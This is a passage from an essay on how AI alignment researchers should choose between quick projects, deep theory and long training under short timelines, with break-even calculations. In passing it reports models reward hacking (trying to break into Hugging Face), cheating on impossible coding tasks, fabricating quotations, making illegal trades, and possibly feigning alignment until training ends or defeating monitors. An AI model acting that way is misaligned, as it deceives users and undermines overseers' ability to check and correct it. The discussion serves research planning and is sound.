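Some readers thought Soares was demanding a mathematical proof of safety. A defender answered that a proof can't settle whether a system is aligned, and that very little theoretical work tries to produce one. The theorists want to understand how alignment works, and they would count it a success if an AGI did some great feat of engineering without killing everyone.

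The most practical objection was that nobody can tell in advance which work is serial. A funder has to recognise serial work to favour it, and may need knowledge from quick, parallel projects to do so. Asked why Soares's argument needed such foresight, the critic said that it didn't strictly need it, but that the less anyone can foresee, the weaker the reason to favour whatever looks serial. This seems right. Empirical work can also have serial steps, some of which have to wait for better models. In interpretability, for example, researchers can mostly make sense of the visual features inside a deep network trained on millions of photographs, but not of those inside a small network trained on handwritten digits.

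Deep understanding also has a drawback that Soares himself emphasised. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* he says that humanity has poor prospects of aligning smarter-than-human AI without a "science of artificial minds", but he expects such a science to make AI more powerful long before it makes alignment possible. A successful theorist might therefore leave other theorists with less of the time they need.

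### Christiano returns to theory

Christiano made a different case for deep work in 2026, when he returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group, as its executive director. He still advises the US government part-time on AI standards, and he has plenty of urgent practical work to choose from. He addresses his argument to people who think powerful AI may be close.

He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He worries most that they could all break down together. Many researchers try to learn how training shapes a model's motives so that they can adjust the training. But sufficiently capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however people arrange the details, and then no such adjustment would work. Others build monitoring and restraints so that an attempted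 takeover would fail. These stop working when people can no longer recognise an attack even after another AI has pointed it out. Better ways of detecting misalignment are useful in either case, but a developer who detects it still needs a way to respond.

The usual answer is that the world could then slow down and give researchers time. Christiano thinks efforts to slow down would probably win months or years, and that a four-year delay is less likely than not even after dramatic evidence of danger. He also doubts that people would use the time well, since immediate threats would take up most of their attention. AI systems would speed up many things, but their strategic advice and conceptual research might still be what he calls "slop", work that looks good in the short term but fails under closer scrutiny. Even a brilliant AI proposal would be hard to check quickly in an area no human understood.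 He expects the extra time to help, but not enough to make preparing now pointless.

Preparation is possible only if people can already see the problem, and he thinks they can. In 2016 he described how transformative AI might be built from large neural networks, and he thinks the description fits 2026 well. He expects fewer surprises between now and superhuman AI than there were in those ten years. He also wouldn't wait for a failure to show researchers what was missing. He sees no interesting conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get reward and a smarter version of it that would try to take over the US government.

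ARC's plan is close to the invented theorist's five-year agenda. If you give GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, simple, randomly generated maths problems, you can count how often it gets them right, but nobody can work out that rate from the arithmetic inside the network. This would be unusual elsewhere in science. If simulated billiard balls keep collecting on one side of the table, somebody eventually works out why, and the explanation gives roughly the right numbers. ARC wants such explanations for neural networks. If researchers knew why a model answers truthfully in training, they could predict whether it would stop once it believed that training was over. They could then design a better loss function, the score that training tries to minimise, and train the model with it.

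Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to hold, is that every regularity of this kind has an explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. Mathematicians discovered and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Neural networks learn far more complicated patterns through gradient descent, an automatic process that adjusts their parameters a little at a time, and ARC hopes that a similar process could search for the explanations.

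He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Counting smaller benefits as well, he thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. These are his own guesses, published while he was recruiting. But even if they were all halved, the work would still be a respectable bet, since few projects of similar size can plausibly claim to reduce the total risk by even a thousandth.

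Soares's long pieces of research can't be finished before 2029. Christiano thinks ARC's project, though also deep, has some chance of succeeding by then, and that ARC has a fair chance of finding out sooner if it won't. His plan also includes early tests, which people usually consider an advantage of sprints.

Christiano's career shows what long training can produce, but it gives much less support to long training for novices. He was already writing about alignment ten years ago, and much of the case for his bet rests on the judgment he has developed over that time. The graduate can't acquire that judgment in a year, though she might join ARC as a contributor if it accepted her. If she starts a doctorate in 2027 in order to run a project like his in 2032, she is betting that the question will still be open then.

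He doesn't want most people to follow him either. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding of how AI systems behave, with a little effort reserved for the most promising new methods.

### Whether a deep problem remains

Some researchers think the deep problem has largely gone away. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a report from early 2026, describes two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

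They are optimistic mainly because language models learn about human values from ordinary text and because new models have improved on old ones gradually, which lets developers make mistakes and correct them. Garriga-Alonso thinks no single new model will be so far ahead of the rest that one failure can't be undone. If he is right, researchers don't need a theory that works the first time.

Garriga-Alonso gives his evidence in *Alignment will happen by default*. In one experiment, a model playing a stock trader received an inside tip while its colleagues pressed it for results, and it often made the illegal trade. Misbehaviour fell to almost nothing when the instructions strongly discouraged insider trading, and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. He concludes that the model was trying to work out what its employers wanted. In another study, researchers built a lie detector from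 a model's activations and rewarded the model for passing it, and lies fell from 25% to 5%. He had expected the model to learn to fool the detector.

Readers disagreed about how honest the models are. One complained that his models lied to him every day, while another said that his seldom lied and that most of the false statements models make aren't lies. One reader asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it couldn't read, and it made them up. When he insisted on genuine ones, it made up more. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document, called the result a reliability problem, and conceded that it shifted his view a little. Another reader cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt told it to report the problem instead.

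People found those failures by checking, so the failures don't show that a deep problem exists. The people Transformer asked think the deep problem arises when checking no longer works. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because no model is really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees that much will start to fail once models are far more capable than people, although simple methods of supervising them have worked better than he expected. But Leike also writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable, after a period in which heavily trained models lied and cheated a good deal.

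*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that people can correct a model when they can read and judge what it did, but have nothing reliable to correct it against when the work is too complicated to follow. Evan Hubinger worries most about training models on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. Gaining money and influence helps with almost any such task, and a model that acquires its own goals through this training has a reason to look aligned until training ends. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 20–25%, and nearly two years later he thought developers had done too little of this training to tell how dangerous it is. Where there was evidence, on the separate danger that a model becomes misaligned just by learning to predict text, he cut his estimate from 5–10% to 1–5%.

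A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* objects that the field has learned something about the hard cases too. The way companies build capable AI has shown that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimisation, contrary to what older arguments led many people to expect. This is a fair reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, but it doesn't show how well people will supervise work they don't understand, because they have hardly had to do it yet.

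Few people seem to be working directly on that problem. *A central AI alignment problem*, another of Soares's essays, says that almost nobody focuses on the central technical question of how to aim a powerful AI at anything at all. *PSA*, whose authors work on other areas of AI safety, also finds little research that unarguably tries to align superintelligence. The amount depends on what counts as such research, and the authors say they aren't sure what to include.

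Even if the deep problem is real, solving it may not take decades of theory. Hubinger believes in the problem as firmly as anyone at Anthropic, and most of the work he recommends is experimental. He particularly wants researchers to study the danger from training on long tasks by deliberately making models misaligned, so that they can practise finding and fixing a fault they already know about. He thinks the field can probably start now, without waiting for Soares's new generation.

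## The case for starting deep work that AI systems will finish

In Soares's toy model, people do all the research, and under the graduate's forecast they run out of time. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), a short post by Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can begin a theory that would take them decades to complete and leave the rest to later AI systems.

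### Nesov's argument

Nesov expects AI systems to do much of the research at some point, first as assistants and later on their own. How well people can direct these systems towards useful problems will depend on how well somebody already understands those problems. A vague request for a theory of agency would leave nearly every decision to the AI, but a researcher who has spent a year clearing up confusions about agency could ask for something much more specific. So partial progress can be useful even if it comes only months before the AI systems that use it.

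Nesov's argument, unlike Soares's defence of long projects, works even for someone who gives almost no weight to longer timelines. He applies it mainly to agent foundations and decision theory (the study of rational choice). Interpretability and AI control, which tries to restrain systems that may be untrustworthy, could be useful soon, so they need this defence less.

The argument requires AI that can continue a theory to arrive some time before AI so powerful that the theory comes too late. If capable assistants appeared at the start of 2028, they would have two years on the graduate's forecast. They could take each step faster than a person, but serial work might be as hard to divide among a thousand copies as among a thousand people. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post explaining his return to theory, Christiano expects AI systems to have this difficulty when calendar time is very short.

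One commenter on Nesov's post compared the situation to ageing research, where AI may eventually take over but can't go back and collect decades of measurements that nobody made. Alignment theory has no obvious equivalent to those measurements. A capable AI could probably redo a human theorist's work from scratch, so the value of starting now is the time it saves and the direction it gives to later work.

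### Writing for a successor

Suppose the senior theorist with the five-year agenda concludes that he has only two years. If he still wants to finish, he will hurry towards a technique that developers can use. If he plans to hand the agenda over for later AI systems to continue, he will state exactly what kind of upper limit on dangerous behaviour he is looking for, and write down each definition he tried with the counterexample that ruled it out. He might also build a few dozen networks small enough that he can count every instance of dangerous behaviour, so that anyone proposing a limit can check it against the true figure.

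Mathematicians already leave each other problems in this form. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a claim about the limits of quantum computers, had been open for more than a decade when an AI system produced a proof. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that the system improved the result twice and that Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted the final version. The system started from an exact claim and its answer could be checked mechanically, but few alignment problems meet both conditions.

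ARC has been trying to make its own problem more precise. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano uses a chess program to show what he would accept as an explanation of a neural network. By analysing the network and the rules, you should be able to predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computing than it would take to play enough games for an equally good estimate. ARC can't yet do this even for very simple networks, and Christiano says that having a fairly precise sense of "explain" makes it obvious that the work isn't done. One commenter replied that he had fully explained some of ARC's small test networks, including one with 432 parameters, and posted a summary written by Anthropic's model Fable. His code is private, so most readers can't check the claim, but ARC would know what to check for.

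ARC has also turned part of its problem into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, where entrants try to improve on its algorithms for estimating what small random networks do. People were writing down problems for future machines before Nesov's post. *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* rewarded people for describing pieces of alignment research that a language model might do, and its organisers noted that future models might solve tasks that current ones couldn't.

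A clear question may not be enough, though. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Some problems are also much easier to hand over than others. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* (2026) recommends problems where people can tell real progress from work that only looks good, many agents can work at once, and short pieces can be split off. It also helps if the problem bears directly on aligning superintelligence and if AI companies can see the point of it. Agent foundations, the field Nesov most wants people to prepare, falls short on several of these criteria. The essay uses it as an example of serial work and says companies are unlikely ever to assign all their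 automated researchers to infra-Bayesianism, an abstract theory of how an agent should reason when it can't fully describe its world.

That is a serious practical problem for Nesov, but the theorist can also use it to decide where to put his effort. If he can split off a piece that would take a person two hours, AI can help with that piece years before it can replace him. The essay's rough date for replacing alignment researchers was 2031, from an AI Futures Project model. That group has since moved its forecasts considerably earlier.

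### What the work costs and whether it misleads

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but he guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. Neither he nor anyone else in the discussion gave a calculation. If he is right, a theory that would be worth five times as much as a quick project given plenty of time is worth only half as much under short timelines, while one that would be worth thirty times as much is still worth three times as much. His estimate is compatible with most of what Nesov argues, since Nesov shows only that some of the value survives, but not with the title of the post.

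Charbel-Raphaël was more concerned that every hour a researcher spends on deep theory is an hour she doesn't spend on testing current models or on policy, and he doubted that theory was the better use of it. Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter, advised leaving engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy, which partly answers this concern. If an AI assistant in 2028 can run in a day an experiment that would take the graduate three months now, she loses less by working on theory in the meantime. But waiting doesn't help a developer who needs the result before 2028, as Anthropic needed its tests of Sonnet 4.5 before release.

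The time required also depends heavily on who does the work. A senior theorist who takes two months to write up what he already knows gives up far less than a newcomer who needs four years to reach the same point.

Charbel-Raphaël also worried that the theory might be wrong. AI systems that start from flawed ideas could entrench them, so he thought it might be better to give them less but higher-quality guidance, perhaps about methods or ways of verifying results. ARC's recent history shows this danger. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* a plan to explain a network's behaviour piece by piece within a limited budget. ARC would have needed a method for deciding which behaviours to spend the budget on, and Matolcsi considered this problem crucial and extremely hard. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had become more concrete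 and no longer seemed to need such a method. If ARC had given its agenda to a thousand AI researchers in early 2025, many might have worked on a problem that ARC was about to drop.

The same episode also supports Nesov, since another year of human work gave any successor a better starting point. An AI that wasn't given the theory would still be biased, because it would choose among the directions that people had already made clear, which would tend to be the ones with the most papers. A handover that includes a test at least lets the AI find out if the idea is wrong. Tests on the theorist's tiny networks would expose some of his bad definitions, though not one that worked on every tiny network and failed on large ones.

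He also suspected theorists of motivated reasoning, because the argument gives them a reason to carry on with what they were already doing. Another commenter called the post "cope". Theorists do have an interest in believing the argument, which is a good reason to ask them for evidence that AI systems can use what they write.

### Access to AI researchers

A well-prepared agenda is useless if nobody runs it. Jurkovic argued that AI companies will own the AI workforce, so an agenda their leaders don't respect will probably get none of it. He concluded that researchers should put a lot of effort into credibility and into an account of how their work would help that many people accept. (He allowed that AI agents might see the value of an unpopular idea themselves and persuade their managers.)

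John Wentworth, the theorist whose separate programme Soares mentioned, disagreed. He said that no company stays far ahead for long, and that if even one of the leaders keeps selling access to its models, outsiders can use them on whatever they like. He thought theorists should learn to use AI systems productively as researchers rather than try to persuade executives.

Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies have far more computing power than anyone else and will keep more of it for themselves once AI speeds up their own research, so outsiders might get faster and still fall behind. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power. Thane Ruthenis suggested that all the leading companies might stop offering their best models to the public once the models became extremely useful for cyberwarfare, or might sell only to large, wealthy customers whose identity they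 had checked. He added that if progress speeds up, being 90 days behind could mean a gap as wide as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Events in 2026 partly support each side. In April, Kai Williams explained why Anthropic thought its latest model too dangerous to release (reprinted in Fred Talks, 2026). The fears were about security, as Ruthenis had predicted. OpenAI then rated its model Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for a wide release. According to OpenAI's launch announcement in September, a limited group of organisations got Astra first, and paying customers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

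So far this is closer to what Wentworth expected. A theorist who wants help with definitions and proofs loses little when a model refuses to write attacks on computer networks, and a delay of a few days doesn't matter to him. He loses more when a company keeps a model to itself for months, especially if it is the first that can do his kind of research. Teixeira's point about computing power still stands. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, which a small group can afford now and then, while a company could run thousands of such attempts. ARC evidently doesn't take access for granted, because it wants to hire someone whose duties include securing access to models and computing power.

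### Trusting the successor

Kajus, another reader of Nesov's post, thought the whole idea depended on whether people could trust the AI that takes over the work. A second reader objected that any AI able to help that much would probably have its own aims, and a third replied that current systems didn't. That reply was easier to defend in April 2025 than it is now, because models have since tried to break into Hugging Face for reward.

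*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI-run alignment research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that automation could fail in many ways. He still wants people to try extremely hard to automate the research safely, because making superintelligence safe might take a huge amount of work in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

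Nesov's argument contains a partial reply. People who hand over a well-understood problem rely on the AI's judgment less than people who ask it to decide what matters, though how much less depends on the problem. If Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs to trust the proof's author, but Lean can't check whether the theorem captures what people were worried about. One commenter concluded that, if AI help is close, researchers should now prioritize ways of verifying an approach and finding out whether it can work at all. He also named topics that people should be wary of handing over, including how to hide things from an AI.

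### What theorists have handed over so far

No theory group seems to have given AI systems a whole agenda yet. ARC comes closest among those that have described their plans. When Christiano returned, it advertised for an "automation lead" to build better tools and make sure the group automates itself as quickly as possible. He says language models can increasingly do ARC's technical work, but for now researchers do it with a lot of AI assistance. ARC's hiring page is more tentative. It mentions "automation engineers" but gives no timetable for hiring them.

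Other theorists report similar or smaller changes. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion from March 2026, one researcher said that Claude Code was good at simple experiments but had mediocre taste, and that otherwise AI was still mostly "Google Search Plus Plus". By October, one writer reported developing the mathematics of a game theory post, republished by LessWrong.ru (2026), "with substantial AI assistance". Companies have gone further with problems where results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems work on ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure.

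Theorists may find it as hard to write the agenda down as to get an AI to follow it. Matolcsi spent fifteen months at ARC and volunteered early on to explain its plans to the public. He kept putting it off because he could never present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu, and he left without fully understanding their thinking. An AI system with only ARC's published work would not even have had his conversations with them to learn from. If ARC's plan is now as concrete as Christiano says, another attempt to explain it should be easier.

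### What a newcomer would need to learn

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions. An AI can propose twenty precise definitions of "deceptive alignment", but somebody has to judge which of them captures the original worry, and in March he thought AI was unlikely to take over that judgment within eighteen months. Three of the five agendas he considered still lacked the right questions. He would therefore fund experienced people with good research taste, and stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments that others have specified.

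Nesov's argument gives people who can already state deep problems well, such as the senior theorist, a strong reason to do so now. It doesn't by itself justify the graduate starting a five-year apprenticeship to acquire that skill. A doctorate might make her very good at it, but on her forecast the AI systems would need her problem statements by about 2028, well before she finished.

She could still help with a handover in less time. Most of ARC's researchers first join as visitors, typically for ten weeks. ARC looks for a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science but doesn't require machine learning experience. In ten weeks with the theorist, she could look for counterexamples to his latest definition, or write up his failed definitions while he is there to correct her. Given Matolcsi's experience, she shouldn't expect to write up the whole agenda.

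Jurkovic also gave one reason to want formal credentials. He thought there might be a period when AI agents can carry out research but not manage it, and companies hire human experts to supervise large numbers of these agents. Those companies would probably prefer people with recognised qualifications or existing contacts. A doctorate would help the graduate get such a job only if the companies were still hiring when she finished it.

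## How the answer depends on the timeline forecast

Quick projects, long training and handovers all have to produce results before a date that nobody knows. The graduate's best guess is that it is about three years away. How long she can spend training also depends on how likely she thinks much earlier and much later dates are, and a short calculation shows how much this matters.

### A break-even calculation

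The numbers in this example are made up. A sprinter spends three months learning the job and then produces one unit of useful research a year. An apprentice trains for four years, producing nothing, and then produces k units a year. Both stop being useful at the deadline, when transformative AI arrives. How large must k be for them to have the same expected output?

The simplest forecast gives the deadline the same chance of arriving in every year. If the median is m years away, the chance that the deadline is still to come halves every m years, so after t years it is 2^(−t/m). Anyone who finishes training before the deadline then has the same average time left, about 1.44 × m years, however long the training took. (It is odd that the deadline never gets any closer, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.) Expected output is the chance of finishing training, times the average time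 left, times the yearly rate:

- Sprinter: 2^(−0.25/m) × 1.44m × 1
- Apprentice: 2^(−4/m) × 1.44m × k

The average time left cancels out, and the two options are equal when k = 2^(3.75/m), where 3.75 is the number of extra years the apprentice trains.

If the median is three years, the sprinter has a 94% chance of finishing her training and the apprentice about 40%, so the apprentice has to work about 2.4 times as fast to make up for the lower chance. With a median of two years, the apprentice has to work 3.7 times as fast, and with ten years only 1.3 times. Whether four years of training make anyone 2.4 times as productive has to be determined empirically, not from the formula.

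If the deadline is certain to fall at year 3, the sprinter gets 2.75 years of work and the apprentice gets none, so no k is large enough for her to break even. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at year 2 or year 20, the sprinter gets either 1.75 or 19.75 years of work, an average of 10.75. The apprentice gets either 0 or 16 years, an average of 8, so she breaks even at k = 10.75/8, or about 1.34.

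| Forecast for the deadline | Chance it comes before the apprentice finishes | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year, median 1 year | 94% | 13.5 |
| Same chance every year, median 2 years | 75% | 3.7 |
| Same chance every year, median 3 years | 60% | 2.4 |
| Same chance every year, median 10 years | 24% | 1.3 |
| Certain at year 3 | 100% | None is enough |
| Certain at year 11 | 0% | 1.54 |
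| Even odds of year 2 and year 20 | 50% | 1.34 |

### Why the spread matters

The spread of a forecast can matter as much as its median. Two of the forecasts in the table have a median of three years. The apprenticeship is hopeless if that date is certain, but if it is uncertain, the apprenticeship is worthwhile for anyone who expects training to raise her output about two and a half times.

The last two rows show why. In both, the deadline is eleven years away on average, yet the apprentice does better when it is uncertain, even though she then has a 50% chance of producing nothing. If the deadline moves from year 11 to year 2, she loses only the seven years of output she would have had, but if it moves to year 20, she gains nine. The sprinter loses or gains nine years, so uncertainty doesn't change her average output.

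Disagreement among forecasters has the same effect. Suppose the graduate trusts two forecasters equally. Each gives the deadline a constant chance of arriving each year, but one has a median of two years and the other a median of twenty. The first forecast puts the break-even at 3.7 and the second at 1.1. The graduate should combine them by averaging the expected outputs, which gives a break-even of 1.2, rather than by averaging the two break-evens, which gives 2.4. The result is close to the second forecaster's figure because nearly all the research that either the sprinter or the apprentice can expect to do falls in the case where that forecaster is right.

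That result depends on counting a year of work in 2045 the same as a year in 2027, and on the forecast's long tail. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend towards some level of ability will usually think the deadline more likely each year as the trend approaches that level. This makes a very late date less likely than it would be under a constant yearly chance with the same median, which raises the break-even.

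### Learning on the job, unfinished projects and obsolete work

The example is biased against the sprinter because it assumes she never improves. If she instead works at rate 1 until year 4 and at rate s afterwards, the break-even becomes s + 2^(3.75/m) − 1. If four years of short projects double her output, the apprentice needs a k of about 3.4 when the median is three years, and about 2.3 when it is ten. The apprenticeship's value therefore depends on how much more she learns from it than from the same time spent on short projects.

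Doctoral students do research before they graduate, so the comparison should also count the apprentice's output during training. If she works at half the sprinter's initial rate while she trains, k needs to exceed s by only half as much. With a three-year median and a sprinter whose output doubles, k falls from 3.4 to 2.7.

The assumption of a steady rate of output also fits short projects better than deep ones, which may be worth little until they are finished. The chance of finishing a project that takes S years is 2^(−S/m).

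| Time needed | Median 2 years | Median 3 years | Median 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 years | 18% | 31% | 71% |
| 9 years (4 of training, then 5 of work) | 4% | 12.5% | 54% |
| 25 years | 0.02% | 0.3% | 18% |

With a three-year median, an experienced researcher who plans to spend the next five years on short projects can expect to get about three years of them done before the deadline. If he spends those five years on one deep problem instead, he has a 31% chance of finishing in time, so the result has to be worth about 9.4 years of his ordinary output to match the short projects. With a ten-year median, it has to be worth only six. One of Soares's 25-year pieces would have to be worth about 1,400 years of ordinary output if the median is three years, or 67 if it is ten. Soares might still favor the long pieces, since he thinks the other research can't succeed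 without them. The required values are also lower if an unfinished project has some value, as Nesov argues it will when AI systems can continue it.

AI may also make human research obsolete before transformative AI arrives. If this always happens a year earlier, and transformative AI has a constant chance of arriving each year, both people lose the same proportion of their expected output, so the break-even k doesn't change. But if transformative AI is certain to arrive at year 6 and human research becomes obsolete at year 5, the break-even k rises from about 2.9 to 4.75.

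A simpler approach is to use the forecast date when human work stops being useful as the deadline. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, and thinks her own research will be worthless once a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, should use a median of about one year until that deadline. For training to be worthwhile, it would have to multiply her output by more than thirteen.

However, novices' work might become obsolete sooner than experts'. If the median deadline is two years for the sprinter and three for the apprentice, the break-even falls from 2.4 to about 1.5.

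### When labour does the most good

The calculations so far assume that a year of research has the same value whenever the deadline falls. If it is worth more when the deadline is early, the case for long training is weaker. In the example with even odds of year 2 and year 20, giving each year of work in the early case three times the weight raises the break-even from 1.34 to 1.56. A weight of ten raises it to 2.3, and a weight of one half lowers it to 1.29. The effect is moderate because even the sprinter has less than two years for research in the early case.

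Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gave a systematic account of such differences in July 2014. (An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) His main reason for waiting was that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making a certain kind of AI safe may discover that a different kind mattered, or that ordinary AI companies would have done her work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

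Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. One is course setting, which means checking whether the field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. Another is self-improvement. Ord's example was a university degree, which is better to take early because there is more time to use what it teaches. He also included growth, which is work that leads to more work later, such as investing money or persuading other people to join. An hour spent building a movement in its early days might well produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought growth and course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much early on, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

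Another reason to start early was the need for serial time, which he called serial depth, but it was the one he was least sure of. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25.

Ord concluded in 2014 that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He relied on a survey that gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. For someone who expects transformative AI in 2029, most of the considerations now favour research on specific risks. She can run experiments on systems that probably resemble the ones she is worried about, so nearsightedness is a much smaller problem, while a degree or a new organisation has little time to produce enough benefit to justify the effort. If transformative AI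 arrives in 2038, Ord's current median, both still have about twelve years.

### The case for working on early deadlines

If AI comes early, fewer people will have had the chance to work on the problem, so each of them makes more difference. Ord's essay left out this effect. After his Oxford colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed it out, Ord added a note saying that it could be large.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 100 to 200 person-years then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra person-year adds about ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

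He compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that, using estimates from researchers at his institute. In their median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra effort was worth about three times as much on the early problem, despite its much lower probability.

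A second version assumed that any work done now increases all later work in proportion. This favours the later problem, because the increase has more time to build up. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the median answer was three times as much for the later one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two versions.

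The individual answers varied so much that, in the first version, combining the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt drew only modest conclusions. One was that neither kind of work beat the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in either could be better than a typical one in the other.

Without the probabilities, his medians make a unit of work 15 times as valuable on the early problem in the first version and three times as valuable in the second. In the two-date example, these weights would put the break-even at 2.9 and 1.6. The weights don't transfer directly, because his early period covered twenty years and would contain both dates. But they show that a strong argument from neglect can more than double the k an apprentice needs.

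### What a success would be worth

Missing from this argument is leverage, which Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They use the term for the impact a strategy would have if AI arrived on a given schedule, regardless of how likely that schedule is. They compare futures in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

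One analysis distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future. Work has takeover impact if it makes an AI takeover less likely. This impact equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Work has trajectory impact if it makes a future without a takeover better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. This impact equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Alignment research mostly has takeover impact.

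To estimate how good the future would be, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities for 2027 and four for 2035, then multiplied each set. These were the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, putting people with good enough values in charge, and letting those people reflect and bargain well. Taylor's figures for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which give 0.21, and her result for 2035 was 0.27. MacAskill's results were much lower, at 0.044 and 0.068, but the ratios are similar. A future without takeover is worth about 30% more on the 2035 schedule by Taylor's estimates, and about 50% more by MacAskill's.

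Both also rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. (Multiplying Taylor's four figures for 2045 gives 0.157, and not the 0.14 in her table, so the gap she reports there is somewhat too large.)

An alignment researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 schedule would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 schedule to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this, because fewer governments and philanthropists will have acted by 2027 and more risk will be left to remove. They favour schedules closer to 2035 for funders, because spending large sums well, starting new projects and training people all take time. They tentatively favour 2045 for trajectory impact.

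Forethought thinks people like the researcher with ten years' experience who spent two weeks testing a lie detector should work on short timelines. The graduate is not yet in that group. Her contribution has to grow before it can do much, so her position is in some ways more like a funder's, although Forethought gives no estimate for beginners.

MacAskill and Taylor's estimates are also uncertain. They say that on a different day they might have rated the 2027 future highest, and they care less about the numbers than about the general point that the value of reducing a risk depends on what happens if the attempt succeeds. But a difference of 30–50% is small compared with Cotton-Barratt's median estimate that the later problem would get ten times as much work. If he is anywhere near right, how neglected a problem is matters more to an alignment researcher than how good the future would be.

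Which timelines a person should plan for can depend on how likely they think disaster is, as Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on*. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may believe that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, and should then focus on short timelines. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may believe that humanity survives mostly in futures where AI takes a long time, and should then invest in those. Soares reasoned in the second way when he planned for the possibility of more time.

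Delaney thinks the arguments for planning around short timelines are slightly stronger, partly because people can switch from short-term plans to long-term ones more easily than the reverse. He notes, though, that some work, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end. He suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. If the median is three years and the chance of arrival is the same every year, that date is about eighteen months away. If the graduate treated it as certain, no longer apprenticeship could be worthwhile, whatever it taught her. Delaney calls his rule very simplistic and says that people should in theory weigh their impact across all possible dates, which is what the break-even calculation does.

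### Ord's case for broad timelines

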